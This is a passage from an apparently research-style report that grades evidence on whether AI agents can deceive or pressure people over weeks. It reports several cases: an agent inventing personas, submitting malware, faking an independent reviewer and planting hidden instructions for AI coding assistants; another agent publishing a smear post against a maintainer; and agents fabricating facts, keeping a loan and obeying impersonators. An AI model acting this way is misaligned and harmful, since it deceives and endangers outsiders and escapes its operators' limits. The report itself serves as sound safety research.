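The experiment ran for four months, but the archive doesn't show that its AI accounts kept up false identities for that long. It contains 1,532 comments by 33 accounts in 1,515 threads. (The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783 comments.) On average, an account posted about 46 comments, or roughly one every three days. At most 17 comments could have followed an earlier AI comment in the same thread, so the accounts nearly always made their argument once and then moved on to another discussion.

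The personas existed mainly inside individual comments. The moderators listed identities including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the whole archive and found first-person claims about identity in 42.9% of the comments, or about 20 per account.

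The published description of the system doesn't include any step that showed the model the account's earlier comments. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, points to a planning document that allowed the model to make up a persona when replying. With about 20 such claims and no memory of earlier ones, the model could easily have presented the same account as a nurse in one thread and an engineer in the next.

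It is not known whether this happened, because Jaidka and Ahmed labelled each comment separately and did not compare comments from the same account. The archive names the accounts, so someone could still make that comparison with fairly little effort. It would be a demanding test, because any Reddit user could have opened an account's profile and read its other comments, whereas a scammer chatting with one of Chatterbox's personas saw only their own conversation.

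*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) comes a little closer to testing consistency. The researchers gave small models eight fixed personas, had them reply to 180 threads from the same forum, and scored how well the replies matched each persona's description. But each reply was independent of the others, and the study didn't test whether readers believed them.

The accounts in the Zurich experiment operated on a public forum for months, but the experiment did not demonstrate that any of them kept a consistent persona over that time.

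### Whether anyone noticed

The researchers write that users of the forum, which is meant to be a human space, "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". The moderators apparently didn't notice either, since they learned of the experiment from the researchers.

Users' silence is weak evidence that nobody was suspicious, though. The forum's rules appear to discourage users from accusing each other of being fake. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 would not stop people from discussing the AI accounts. A user who suspected a machine may have ignored it or reported it privately. Each account usually commented only once in a thread, so a reader usually had one comment of about 226 words to judge and rarely got a reply to a follow-up question.

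Reddit's own systems disrupted most of the accounts. Of the 34 accounts that Jaidka and Ahmed count in the experiment, the moderators listed 13 as still active, and Reddit had removed the rest for breaking its terms of service. *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that Reddit's spam filters had shadowbanned 21 accounts, hiding their comments from other users without telling the account holder. This doesn't show that Reddit recognised AI writing, because spam filters often respond to patterns of behaviour. Hiding the comments also left other users little chance to become suspicious of them.

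The comments may also have been recognisable to anyone who studied them together. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 93.3% contained disagreement or correction and 74.8% appealed to an outside source, far higher shares than earlier studies found in human comments on the forum. They did not compare the AI comments with human replies in the same threads, so some of the difference could come from the topics.

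The evidence that AI accounts go unnoticed on a public forum is weak. It comes mainly from a statement by the people who ran the accounts. A researcher had also reviewed every comment, and the platform had removed most of the accounts by the time the moderators published their list.

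## Two agents that acted against open-source maintainers

In the experiments on fraud, phishing and persuasion, people chose to have a model deceive or persuade someone. But in 2026, two agents began pressuring strangers even though their operators had given them purely technical tasks. One was hacking a simulated network in a government test, and the other was fixing bugs in scientific software.

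Both agents chose targets in open-source software, where anyone can propose a change to a program's code. A maintainer, often a volunteer, decides whether to accept it, so an agent needs a person's approval to get its code into the program.

### A hacking test that reached real people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability in cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. In July 2026 it was comparing a new range with an older one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs, took the other two.

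Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with such actions must be Mythos 5's, which is 21% of its total. The remaining five models took no such actions in their 44 runs. The 21% doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 tried to deceive people, because some of the 19 actions involved little or no deception, such as an appeal against an account suspension. AISI attributes most of the 19 to one sustained line of activity. The runs also influenced each other, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

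In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent looking for a way into the simulated network searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for words related to the exercise. It found a small network-scanning program called myNetwork. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the developer's email address used a domain the agent had already seen in the range's records of internet lookups. The agent mistakenly concluded that infecting the program would give it control of a machine in the exercise, but the developer had no connection with the test.

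The agent opened a GitHub account under an invented name and proposed a change to myNetwork that contained hidden malware. This is a supply-chain attack, which tampers with a program to reach the people who use it. The agent also researched the maintainers, emailed two developers under invented identities, sent files, and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them. It signed off in Danish in one message to a Danish-speaking maintainer, according to a reader's summary of AISI's technical paper posted under Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

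No one at AISI suggested or approved any of these steps. Staff learned of them on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

### The argument with a student

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, noticed the malware in the proposed change and posted a public warning. He was neither the maintainer nor an appointed reviewer. He was looking for projects that would improve his CV after more than 20 internship rejections.

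The agent replied that its code was harmless. It then created a second account for "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to post a comment claiming to have reviewed the change and urging the maintainer to accept it. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), a post about AISI's technical paper, describes a summary of the agent's reasoning that shows it wanted this second comment to look like independent feedback. The agent also tried to hide where its traffic came from and to make its earlier activity look harmless.

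Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone" (Carrier Management, 2026). He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, and this confirmed his suspicion. The maintainer eventually agreed and rejected the change.

Demir believed he was arguing with a human, partly because he did not think an AI could lie to developers. The personas therefore passed as human with someone who was already accusing them of sabotage, but they did not get him to withdraw the accusation. He could also test the code himself in an isolated environment, whereas someone in an online romance has no comparable test. He described his doubts from memory a few weeks later, and his account doesn't show how close he came to giving in.

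Reuters could not reach the maintainer, the one person whose approval the agent needed, so it is unclear whether the two accounts influenced the maintainer before the rejection. AISI says that in several cases the attempt narrowly failed and the outcome depended on human vigilance. The agent briefly gained access to the isolated environment where a user with suspicions, apparently Demir, was testing its code.

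The timeline Willison describes covers the whole 34.5-hour run, including the time before the agent had contacted anybody, so the deception was shorter than that. The ten runs together spanned four days, from 25 to 28 July, but those dates don't show how long any one persona lasted.

### What the agents were free to do

AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking activity, to measure what the models could do without them. The public versions of the models have these filters, which might well have stopped the malware. It is less clear that they would have stopped an agent from posing as an engineer to praise a code change.

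Some agents in the new range received the instructions for the older one by mistake. Those instructions made the exercise appear unsolvable within its limits, which gave the agents more reason to look for a solution outside them. But the mistake cannot fully explain the unauthorised actions, because AISI also found them in runs with the right instructions.

The task included no instruction to leave outsiders alone. According to the technical report, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". After reading the published instructions, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that the models had broken no rules and had only found loopholes. A reader of his blog also points to a line that encouraged the agents to try other methods if the first failed.

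"Unprompted" here means only that the model came up with the idea of deceiving a person. AISI set it a hard goal, encouraged persistence and left internet access open. AISI also didn't forbid it from inventing a false identity, which matters for predicting what other agents will do, because few people who give an agent a technical task would think to forbid that.

### Whether the agent took its targets for real

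During the run, the agent called the people it was attacking "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If the agent really believed that, one that knew its targets were real might behave much better. In August AISI could not say whether the agent had believed it.

AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in November in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They had access to the model's full written reasoning. They took the scaffold's summary of the run up to just before the agent submitted its malicious code, and corrected wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the agent was on the real internet.

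From there, the model continued the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated a made-up result for every action, so nobody was at risk. In separate tests, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and what the exercise allowed.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it was working on the task with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs. They counted preparing an attack as continuing, so some of these runs may have ended without an attempt.

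Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued an attack that they said, when asked, would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the contradiction was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such files. It also cited the range's lookup records, which showed only that machines there had contacted common services, including the developer's mail provider. The researchers catalogued 15 types of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to go ahead. They call this motivated reasoning, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the same problem.

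A simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the July attack, because correcting it did not reliably stop the model. But this doesn't show that the model knew it was deceiving a real person. In many of the attacking runs, its reasoning never mentioned possible harm to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions may not reflect what determines its actions.

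AISI was investigating an incident in its own tests and discussed its findings with Anthropic, which made the model, so an outside check would help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is due to review the incident independently, but in November AISI was still sharing the transcripts with it and there were no findings to report. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers other incidents, from Anthropic's own tests.

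### One hundred simulated exercises

AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the July attack was an isolated event. It first used them in a September 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Järviniemi and colleagues later reported results for eight models. Each exercise named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. Claude Opus 5 simulated the network and the outside world. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as an open-source maintainer.

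| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The attack was not an isolated event, at least for Mythos 5. The 500 runs reuse the same 100 exercises, so they provide less information than runs on 500 different exercises would. Even if they counted as only 100 independent runs, the confidence interval around 60% would be about 50% to 69%.

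Simulation is less of a problem here than in the simulated scams, where a model had to stand in for a human victim. This test measures what the agent attempts, and the agent is a real model. However, a model may behave differently if it suspects the situation is simulated. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 stated this in fewer than 10% of its runs.

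The percentages in the table also don't measure social engineering, since an agent can sometimes deliver malicious code without lying to anybody. The researchers recorded creating a fake identity and influencing a human reviewer as separate stages. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but influenced a reviewer in only 6%. Most of its runs filled the context window before they were due to end, so both figures might have been higher with a larger window. The two rates were closer together for the other models.

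GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but the main reason it gave in its reasoning was practical obstacles, not harm to outsiders. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 also stopped mainly because of obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. They might therefore attack more often if it were easier.

The newer Claude models usually stopped because they judged the attack harmful or out of scope. But they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, which Mythos 5 raised as a possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether these models have become safer or just better at recognising a test.

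### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Five months before the AISI incident, another agent put pressure on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, without pretending to be human. Matplotlib is charting software with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh described what happened in four blog posts, beginning with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

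The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to work largely unsupervised. It proposed a change to matplotlib's code. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human who can show they understand each contribution.

On 11 February 2026, the agent published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog attacking Shambaugh. It had gone through his past contributions to build a case that he was a hypocrite, and searched the internet for personal information about him. It accused him of prejudice and claimed that he felt threatened by an AI that could do his work. Shambaugh thinks the aim was to shame him into accepting the code.

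The agent had found the right person, but Shambaugh writes that it ignored context and presented invented details as facts. For example, it blamed the rejection on his insecurity, although he was applying the project's policy. Errors like these would quickly expose an agent that was trying to win someone's trust, because people know the facts of their own lives. They matter less in a public attack, because most readers can't tell which details are false.

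A log of the agent's GitHub activity, which Shambaugh published in his third post on The Shamblog, shows it working day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. The agent published an apology before the 59 hours ended, then kept proposing changes to other projects. Its operator left it running for six days after the attack.

Those figures describe how long the agent was active. In the Casualty Actuarial Society interview *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh says the attack itself took only an hour or two of the 59 hours.

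### What the operator admitted

The operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh's fourth post on The Shamblog reproduces their statement. They had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They told it to find and fix bugs, propose the fixes, respond to comments and write frequent blog posts about its work. They also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

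The operator says they did very little day to day, and that most of their messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, they usually told it to reply without asking them. They deny ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and say their only response to the complaints was to tell the agent to act more professionally. They did not explain why they kept it running afterwards.

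The agent also had a personality file, which described it as important and exceptionally gifted at programming. Its instructions were to hold strong opinions, refuse to back down when it was right, and support free speech, but not to be unpleasant to people or leak private information. The file contained no instruction to attack anybody, and there was no sign of the tricks people use to get round a model's safety training.

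It isn't certain who wrote the combative parts, because the file invited the agent to revise it. The operator doesn't know when the lines about backing down and free speech appeared or changed. Shambaugh points out that the free-speech line contains a spelling mistake, which suggests a person wrote it. If so, the operator shaped the agent's behaviour more than their account of sending it brief messages implies.

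Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He regards the 59 hours of continuous activity as good evidence of autonomy. Activity that long makes it very unlikely that a person typed everything, but a short private message ordering the attack would have left no trace on GitHub, and the operator admits sending short private messages.

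Other evidence suggests that the agent acted autonomously. It produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have, and nobody had much reason to expect that one would attract wide attention. The operator's statement also differs in style from the agent's posts. Still, the operator remains anonymous and could have invented much of their account. Anthropic (2026) cites the case as a real-world warning sign of how autonomous agents can misbehave, which is fair only if the operator was telling the truth.

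### The two agents compared

| | AISI's Mythos 5 agent | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Find data in a simulated network | Fix bugs in scientific software |
| Source of the idea to pressure someone | The model | Probably the model |
| Identity | Invented people | An openly artificial persona |
| Target research | Chose an unrelated project | Found the right person but invented details |
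| Time spent on the target | Less than 34.5 hours | One or two hours on the attack |
| Outcome | The maintainer rejected the code | The attack did not get the code accepted |

The evidence that the AISI agent acted on its own initiative is much stronger than the evidence for MJ Rathbun, because AISI wrote its agent's instructions and has a record of the whole run. For MJ Rathbun, outsiders have only the agent's public activity and one anonymous person's account.

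Only the AISI agent had a false identity to maintain, and it did so poorly. It first insisted that the proposed change contained nothing harmful, then claimed it had accidentally left the suspicious code in after private testing. Anyone following the discussion could see that the two explanations conflicted. MJ Rathbun also contradicted itself, writing in a later comment that it had received guidance from its operator, but also that it had deployed itself and written that guidance.

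The AISI agent adapted quickly when Demir challenged it. Within one run it denied the accusation, made a new excuse, invented a supporter and considered starting again under another identity. But Demir was wary, unlike anyone Chatterbox had to deal with. He already had evidence against the agent, and its new claims gave him more to check.

MJ Rathbun escalated after being rejected, and later apologised. It left the attack online after the apology, so the apology is weak evidence that it had changed its approach. Shambaugh was unusually hard to intimidate because he already knew he was dealing with an AI agent, understood how such agents worked, and had time to publish his own account. He thinks most people would be less prepared.

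Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that a third agent, "Kai Gritun", opened more than 100 proposals in two weeks without disclosing that it was an AI. Several well-known projects accepted its changes, and it emailed maintainers to ask for paid work. But a maintainer who accepts a useful change loses nothing and may not care who wrote it. The case suggests that an undisclosed agent can build a record of real contributions, but it doesn't show that the agent can use that record to get someone to act against their own interests.

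### Grades for starting and for succeeding

There is moderate support for the claim that an agent will start social engineering unprompted under permissive conditions. The July incident left a detailed record, and Reuters checked the exchange with Demir against archived messages and emails. The simulated exercises suggest that Mythos 5 readily attacks outsiders in similar conditions. The MJ Rathbun case adds only weak support, because the operator may have privately instructed the agent to act as it did.

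The grade is below high because AISI produced both the incident report and the simulations, and because the deception of real people occurred mainly in one run of one model. The finding applies to agents with open internet access, a difficult goal and no instruction to leave outsiders alone. It does not cover the public versions of these models with their filters on, or the newer Claude models, which rarely attacked in the simulations.

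The claim that such an agent succeeds is graded "not demonstrated" because neither agent achieved its goal, and Demir's temporary doubt is too little to count as success. But two failures are poor evidence that agents will keep failing. Even if half of all such attempts succeeded, the first two would both fail a quarter of the time.

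## Agents left to pursue ordinary goals for weeks

The AISI agent and MJ Rathbun each spent only hours on the people they pressured. Agents with ordinary jobs have run for much longer. An agent running a shop or a charity appeal has to remember what it has told people, follow its instructions and resume tasks after a break. A deception lasting weeks would require the same abilities, and the agent would also have to maintain a false identity, which these jobs don't require.

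### The shopkeeper that claimed to be human

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, named Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices, chatted with customers on Slack and asked Andon Labs staff to restock the fridge. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context window, so the agent kept notes.

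Claudius lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts. An employee questioned the point of a staff discount when nearly all customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but Anthropic reports that it was offering them again within days. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius mentioned discussing restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After staff replied that a language model can't wear clothes, the agent tried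 to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius then worked out that the date was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which the security team said someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. After giving staff this explanation, Claudius went back to running the shop and stopped claiming to be human.

Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or why it ended. It says parts of the setup were misleading, since the agent's instructions said it was using email when it was using Slack. Nobody had asked Claudius to pose as a human, so the episode is evidence that a model can depart from its assigned identity unprompted. It is poor evidence that a model can pass as human, because the claims were absurd and staff challenged them at once. The chat agent in the seven-day test also made mistakes, such as forgetting a name, but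 people do that too.

### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It now had a customer database, an inventory showing what it had paid for each item, a web browser and a tool for setting reminders. Staff also required it to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

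Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period, and its employees were growing tired of haggling, so the improvement can't be credited to better models alone. The company says the compulsory procedures were among its most effective changes. Procedures and databases belong to the scaffold, so someone running a deceptive persona could also store its biography and past claims in a database and make the agent check them before every reply.

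A second agent was less useful as a supervisor. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, "Seymour Cash", to impose financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds. The two agents sometimes messaged each other all night about "eternal transcendence", until staff rewrote their instructions. Anthropic says both ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. A second copy of a model might therefore be a weak check on whether the first is staying in character.

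Anthropic reported that even the improved shop needed "a great deal of human support". People approved purchases and got the agents out of bad agreements with customers. They also stacked shelves and delivered goods, but the need for that physical work isn't evidence about the agents' coherence.

### Shared goals in AI Village

AI Village is a public experiment by AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do. Each agent has its own computer and email account, and can use the internet and a group chat. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers April to December 2025, when staff set 16 goals for 19 models. The agents worked for two hours each weekday at first and about four by the end of the year. Each goal took 20 to 80 hours, usually spread over one to four weeks, so an agent had to resume the same work from its stored memory each day.

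| Goal | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity, 2025 | About $2,000 | Viewers advised the agents in the chat |
| Organise a live event | 23 people came to a park | Viewers advised the agents in the chat |
| Sell merchandise | About $200 | Staff closed the chat to viewers midway |
| Run an experiment on people | 39 participants, but no control condition | Staff stopped agents misleading participants |
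| Build a newsletter audience | 98 subscribers for the best agent in a week | Viewers were often the audience |
| Raise money for charity, 2026 | $510 from 17 donors | Staff approved outreach, and a supporter gave advice |

The agents reached some real goals over weeks, and Tekofsky describes the later 2025 results as almost fully autonomous. But these successes don't show how well agents persuade strangers, because many of the people who subscribed or bought something already followed the project.

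Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, reports that the 2026 charity appeal raised about a quarter as much as the 2025 appeal, even though the 2026 agents were far more capable and produced several websites and a promotional video. She attributes the drop mainly to lower interest among viewers, who had been the main donors in 2025. The 2026 agents also promoted the appeal mostly to other AI agents, which seldom have money to give.

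### Invented facts and contact with outsiders

In late 2025, Claude agents in the village tried to send about 300 emails to promote a poverty-benefits tool and a game. Most contained invented claims, for example about partnerships with charities. Only a few dozen arrived, because the rest went to addresses that didn't exist.

Tekofsky and her colleagues then searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception. They found 64 cases in which an agent stated that it would fabricate something and then did so, or about one for every 1,700 summaries. The agents made false claims more often than this, because most of the falsehoods came without any stated intention. OpenAI's o3, for instance, regularly filled gaps with plausible placeholder data and later treated the data as real.

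Unlike an accidental falsehood, a planned one requires the deceiver to remember both the truth and the story, and which is which. An agent that forgets it made the story up may sound sincere, but it can't protect the story from facts that contradict it.

Newer models still invent things. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports that Google's Gemini models casually make up data and that GPT-5.5 cheated at the word game Wordle. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 published a series of corrections to its own posts during that year's appeal. One of them announced its third retraction in four days with the "same failure mode". Publishing corrections is a good habit when raising money for charity, but it would be very damaging to an agent trying to keep a false identity.

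The agents' contact with outsiders has mostly been brief and open about who was writing. In December 2025, one agent thanked the programmer Rob Pike for his work in an email that carried the name "Claude Opus 4.5 AI Village". Willison recounts that Pike was furious. Staff have since told the agents not to send unsolicited messages, and in April 2026 the staff added a tool for requesting permission.

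In a 2026 case that went further, Claude Opus 4.6 borrowed play money from a stranger on a prediction market, a website where people bet on future events, and decided not to repay it. According to the title of a post listed in AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers*, the agent borrowed 5,000 units and bet it all on tennis. The play money had no cash value, and deciding not to repay a loan is different from having planned to deceive the lender.

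### Losing track of who is speaking

Unlike an agent running a shop or raising money, an agent deceiving someone has to know exactly whom it is talking to, because telling the target something meant for its operator could ruin the deception. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested how well agents tell people apart in *Agents of Chaos*. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers dealt with six agents by email and on Discord, and many tried to make them fail. Each agent had an owner and a memory stored in files. All six used OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the open model Kimi K2.5.

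In one test, a researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID did not match the owner's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. In that channel, the agent had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and it accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and personality and handed over administrative control.

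The agent failed because it did not carry over what it knew about the person from the first channel. Chatterbox's scaffold avoided this by linking a scammer's chats across platforms. Without such a link, an agent might treat someone whose trust it has spent two weeks building as a stranger.

The agents also obeyed people who had no authority over them. After a researcher complained about a lost message and claimed to be short of time, one agent gave them a list of 124 emails, most of which were unrelated to the researcher. Shapira and colleagues argue that such agents have no reliable model of whom they serve and tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently or most recently. In a long deception, that person would usually be the target. In the shop, an employee similarly persuaded Claudius that a colleague named Mihir had been elected its chief executive, and staff had to take back control.

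Other mistakes would have exposed a persona directly:

- An agent promised to reply "silently via email only" while posting about the matter in a public channel.
- The same agent told a researcher that it had deleted its record of him, then acknowledged in a separate private conversation that it knew him. A second researcher spotted the contradiction.
- Another agent read its own earlier posts as messages from a twin and began publishing its source code to compare the two. It took about six minutes to resolve the confusion.

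The agents resisted some attempts to deceive them. Two agents rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their owner and to have lost control of his accounts. However, they confirmed their decision by asking the Discord account that the researcher had said was stolen.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and ignored OpenClaw's own security advice against exposing an agent to several users, so their cases show that these failures can happen but not how often. Over the two weeks, people prompted most of the agents' actions, and the agents often asked for instructions even after their owners had told them to act alone. Teaching one agent to check its email and reply when appropriate took several days because it kept answering messages it had already answered. Repeated replies like these would give a target good reason to question who was writing.

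### How small errors grow

These deployments suggest four ways in which an agent that performs well on its first day can go wrong by its twentieth.

Lossy summaries are the most basic problem. When the scaffold has the model condense the history, the model tends to keep conclusions and drop the reasons for them. In the next session it has only the summary, so it cannot tell what is missing, and it later condenses that summary too. If each round preserves 98% of the facts, about 36% remain after fifty rounds (0.98⁵⁰). That is close to the 40% that Claude Haiku 5.5 retained under repeated summarising in the memory test by Zhu and colleagues.

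A summary can also change what a fact means. During the 2026 charity appeal, Gemini 3.1 noticed that agents on some discussion threads were only talking to themselves, and made a note to avoid those threads. Tekofsky reports that after Gemini's memory was compressed, the note had become a long list of forbidden threads that threatened "context collapse within the simulation". The same process could turn a persona's harmless remark about a busy brother into a record of a family feud.

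The next mechanism is a false memory that the agent writes down and reuses. The agent guesses at a fact it lacks and saves the guess in its notes without marking it as a guess. In a later session, it acts on the guess as if it were fact and writes more notes that seem to confirm it. In 2025, o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents believed the list existed, and the village lost more than eight hours as a result. Agents can also attribute stored facts to the wrong person. In Zhu and colleagues' test, this error became more frequent as similar entries accumulated.

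Agents seldom correct such memories without help. During the 2026 appeal, they believed that the previous year's total had been $232, a figure from one agent's old page, and celebrated beating it. The real total was $1,984. A staff member corrected them on day 378 of the village. According to AI Digest's summary, which a Claude model wrote, the mistake lasted for weeks, but the appeal had begun on day 366, so the agents could have worked towards the wrong target for at most 12 days.

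A worse case ended in June 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro had spent weeks convinced that an adversary was sabotaging its computer, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026). Staff asked the other agents to help, and AI Village's *Saving Gemini* explains that those agents could take over its computer on request. Gemini ran basic network tests, which disproved its theory, and retracted it the same afternoon. It could have run these tests at any time, but its notes gave it no reason to. When an agent is deceiving someone, the person best placed to correct its false memories is the target, and each correction also gives the target a clue that something is wrong.

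Drift from instructions happens more gradually. The original instructions stay the same length while the conversation grows, so recent messages make up a growing share of what the model reads. Each exception the agent allows also stays in the history as a precedent for the next. Claudius's return to discounts fits this pattern, as does the tendency of o3 and GPT-5 to work on spreadsheets for weeks instead of their assigned goals. An early study of assigned roles found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation, and *ContextEcho* found that summarising the history did not reliably reset the drift.

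An agent can also say it will change its behavior without saving that decision to memory. One agent in the Discord test said it would no longer carry out one researcher's file requests, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting entry about this in its memory files, so it might well have complied again after the next reset.

Finally, an agent's own output becomes its next input, which can trap it in a loop. If it has just written ten messages saying it is waiting, an eleventh is the most natural continuation. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile of the agent, describes it posting near-identical "I will wait" messages hundreds of times, sometimes while diagnosing the loop. Newer models get stuck too, but in loops of activity rather than waiting. A Claude Opus agent joined a small blogging site for AI agents in 2026 and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. Looping also happens outside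 the village. Shapira and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues that found circular exchanges across seven frameworks for running several agents together.

A human correspondent breaks repetitive loops by saying something new. A deceptive agent is in danger when its target stops replying, because an agent running on a timer may then send the same friendly reminder every morning.

Newer models have avoided some of these failures. Tekofsky found that GPT-5.2 had not repeated o3's habits of abandoning goals and inventing resources, and that Gemini 3 Pro coped with setbacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not. Several of the worst examples come from models that are old by late 2026. Some of the village's agents did worse because other agents misled them, a problem that an agent working alone would not have.

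### What a 16-hour time horizon measures

The most widely quoted measure of how long AI agents can work is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this decline, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

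In May 2026, METR estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too easy to support them, so the figure reflects the limits of the test as well as the model's ability.

Sixteen days of contact may take far less than 16 hours of work. If an agent sends a target two messages a day for 16 days, and a person would need five minutes to write each one, the whole correspondence amounts to 160 minutes of human work (2 × 16 × 5), well within the model's horizon. If a deception's difficulty depended only on human working time, much older models could already manage this one.

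The main difficulty in deceiving someone over weeks is waiting and remembering between messages, which METR's tasks don't require. Those tasks also have fixed goals, whereas a target has moods, asks unexpected questions and talks to friends who may be suspicious.

A programmer can rerun a failed task, but an agent can't make a target forget a contradiction, so risk accumulates with each day of contact. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting through each day without a serious slip, and slips are independent, it has only a 44% chance of getting through 16 days (0.95¹⁶). Nobody has measured the daily rate for an agent keeping a false identity, and it can't be calculated from a time horizon.

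A model that handles 16-hour software tasks must be good at planning and at noticing its own errors, and both skills would help it sustain a deception. This makes it more plausible that newer models could sustain one for 16 days, but that is still an extrapolation.

### Active for weeks, consistent for weeks

The evidence that an agent can stay active for weeks is graded high. Separate teams ran the shop, the village and the Discord test, and each kept agents running for at least two weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile records 419 days in the village, and AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* records 178 days and 1,166 hours of activity for a newer model. The grade covers agents that a scaffold wakes on a schedule and whose computers people maintain. It doesn't imply that the activity was useful, since waiting messages count as activity.

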